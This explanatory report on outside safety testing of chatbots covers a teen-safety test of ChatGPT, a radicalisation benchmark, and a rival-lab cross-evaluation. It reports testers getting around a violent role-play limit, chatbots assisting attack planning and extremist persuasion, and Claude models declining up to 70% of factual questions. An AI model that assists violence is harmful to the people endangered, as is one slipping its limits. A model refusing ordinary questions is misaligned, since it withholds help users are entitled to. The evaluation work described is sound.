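The age recognition test stopped halfway through the period that OpenAI says it may need. The two sides agree about what the product does on study time but disagree about whether it is good enough.

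### Findings that favoured the developer

Common Sense Media also confirmed some of OpenAI's claims. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in the test, before and after the launch. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm, and the clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. Because Common Sense Media was campaigning for restrictions on the product, these favourable findings are more convincing than they would be from OpenAI.

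ChatGPT's safeguards are narrower than OpenAI promised. ChatGPT refused explicit romance, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were a partner. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also prohibit first-person violent role-play, but testers got around that limit both before and after the launch.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model gave fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. A month later, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often responded appropriately to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges but became much less safe over longer conversations. Both results can be true because a model can give fewer bad replies than its predecessor and still get worse as a conversation goes on. A developer who graded only single replies would miss this decline.

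Other outside testers have credited companies with progress. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas such as violent extremism. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even though the testers used no tricks to get around its safeguards.

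### Testing chatbots for radicalisation

Outsiders can also test for harms that developers have neglected. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, helped create a benchmark called Elevate and used it to test 11 chatbots. The foundation's Mackenzie Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that earlier safety work on extremism had concentrated on whether chatbots give practical help, such as with planning an attack or making weapons. Elevate tests how they respond at an earlier stage, when someone is exploring an extremist idea or has a grievance.

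A chatbot might refuse to explain how to build a bomb but agree with an angry user that some group deserves to suffer. A company's good results on attack planning therefore neither support nor contradict a result from Elevate.

Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe three steps:

1. *Scenarios.* Researchers write messages that a vulnerable person might send, based on publicly available evidence about extremists. A panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks them.
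2. *Conversations.* A simulated user talks to the chatbot.
3. *Evaluations.* Judges score each conversation against a rubric, with experts' evaluations as the standard for checking automated ones.

In some scenarios, the user asks for information, which tests whether the chatbot recognises a risk and holds back. In others, the user expresses a grievance, which tests whether the chatbot makes their views more extreme. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges fail it. Rice defends this rule by arguing that reasonable people disagree about where venting ends and danger begins. But the rule treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous verdict, so the judges' individual votes would help anyone comparing two chatbots with similar scores.

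The benchmark also depends on simulated users, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Experts can confirm that an opening message is realistic, but an overly agreeable simulated user might drop a grievance after the first calm reply, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

### Small samples and changing products

Outside tests are often small. In one described by Gizmodo, researchers at the CCDH, a campaign group, asked ten chatbots for help with school shootings, political assassinations and other attacks. They ran each test twice and collected 720 responses, 72 per chatbot. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%.

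A sample of 72 responses is large enough to show that Perplexity and Meta AI had a serious problem with these prompts, but it is less useful for estimating precise rates. The margin of error on Claude's 76% is about ±10 points if the responses are independent, or ±14 if the repeats added no new information. Neither margin accounts for the researchers' choice of scenarios.

Companies can also respond to an outside test by saying the product has changed. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Even if true, these replies don't refute the results for the versions tested, and nobody can confirm an improvement without rerunning the test. Common Sense Media faced a similar difficulty during its own test. OpenAI had announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but didn't introduce them until 10 September, more than two weeks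 into the second round.

Developers could avoid some of these disputes by stating which version is live and when each feature starts working. They could also let outsiders repeat a test on a fixed version. Otherwise, the version an outsider tested may no longer be available by the time anyone reads the report.

### Testers with interests of their own

An advocacy group has reasons to find faults, since alarming results attract attention and support its campaigns. It can also depend on the companies it criticises, which gives it a reason to understate faults. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. A reader can't assume that these opposing interests cancel out.

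According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, companies see the findings before publication and can correct facts, but they can't edit the conclusions. That review brought the three-hour linking requirement to light. However, Common Sense Media's overall ratings rest partly on the judgement of its own staff and advisers, and it didn't calculate how well its raters agreed in the ChatGPT for Teens test. A stricter or more lenient group could rate the same responses differently.

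Rival developers have the technical skill that many advocacy groups lack. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and each published a report titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they gave few false answers but were less useful.

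A company gains from its rival's failures, so praise from a rival is better evidence than criticism. But when two companies test each other, each has a reason to be lenient in the hope that the other will be too. Each company also used tests it had developed in-house, probably with its own models in mind. And because the companies had relaxed some safeguards, the results describe the models rather than the products people use.

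### What developers leave out

Reuel and colleagues, cited in the first section, measured how much developers report about their models' effects on society. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, on seven topics. They gave 0 for no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

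The table shows the average scores of four companies' reports.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
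| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Only about 8% of all developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that developers know how to report it but have stopped. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, one developer said companies run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

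The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the difference in quality. A developer's report scores zero on every topic it omits, but Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for those same topics, so they left out any outside paper that covered none of the seven. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

Outside testers can test a public chatbot for bias, but they can't measure how much electricity went into training it or find out what its data workers earned. Requiring developers to disclose those figures would help more than further outside testing.

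### Who can test now

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, as Common Sense Media did, but reporting a fault is harder than it should be. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, though nine allowed public disclosure. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields to fill in. Researchers who found the same fault in several companies' models often had to report it to each company separately.

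Testers who need more than an ordinary account depend on the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that companies usually grant such access through individual contracts with terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Their proposal, from January 2026, would give auditors secure access to confidential material such as training processes, internal records and staff interviews. It describes four levels of assurance:

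- *Level 1* matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a minimum for the most capable AI systems.
- *Level 2* involves more confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
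- *Levels 3 and 4* take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Audit findings would expire when the system changed enough to invalidate them. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from demand for audits, though this doesn't make the proposed safeguards less useful.

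Testers who have access to a model can still depend on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, including computing power, funding and access to the model. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers created tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models. Control over the design alone gave none of the African projects more than partial independence.

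The distinction applies to small products too. An outsider with an ordinary account could choose how to test the stress-support chatbot and publish any results. But the developer could close the account or change the chatbot halfway through the test, and the outsider might not be able to repeat the test on the next version.
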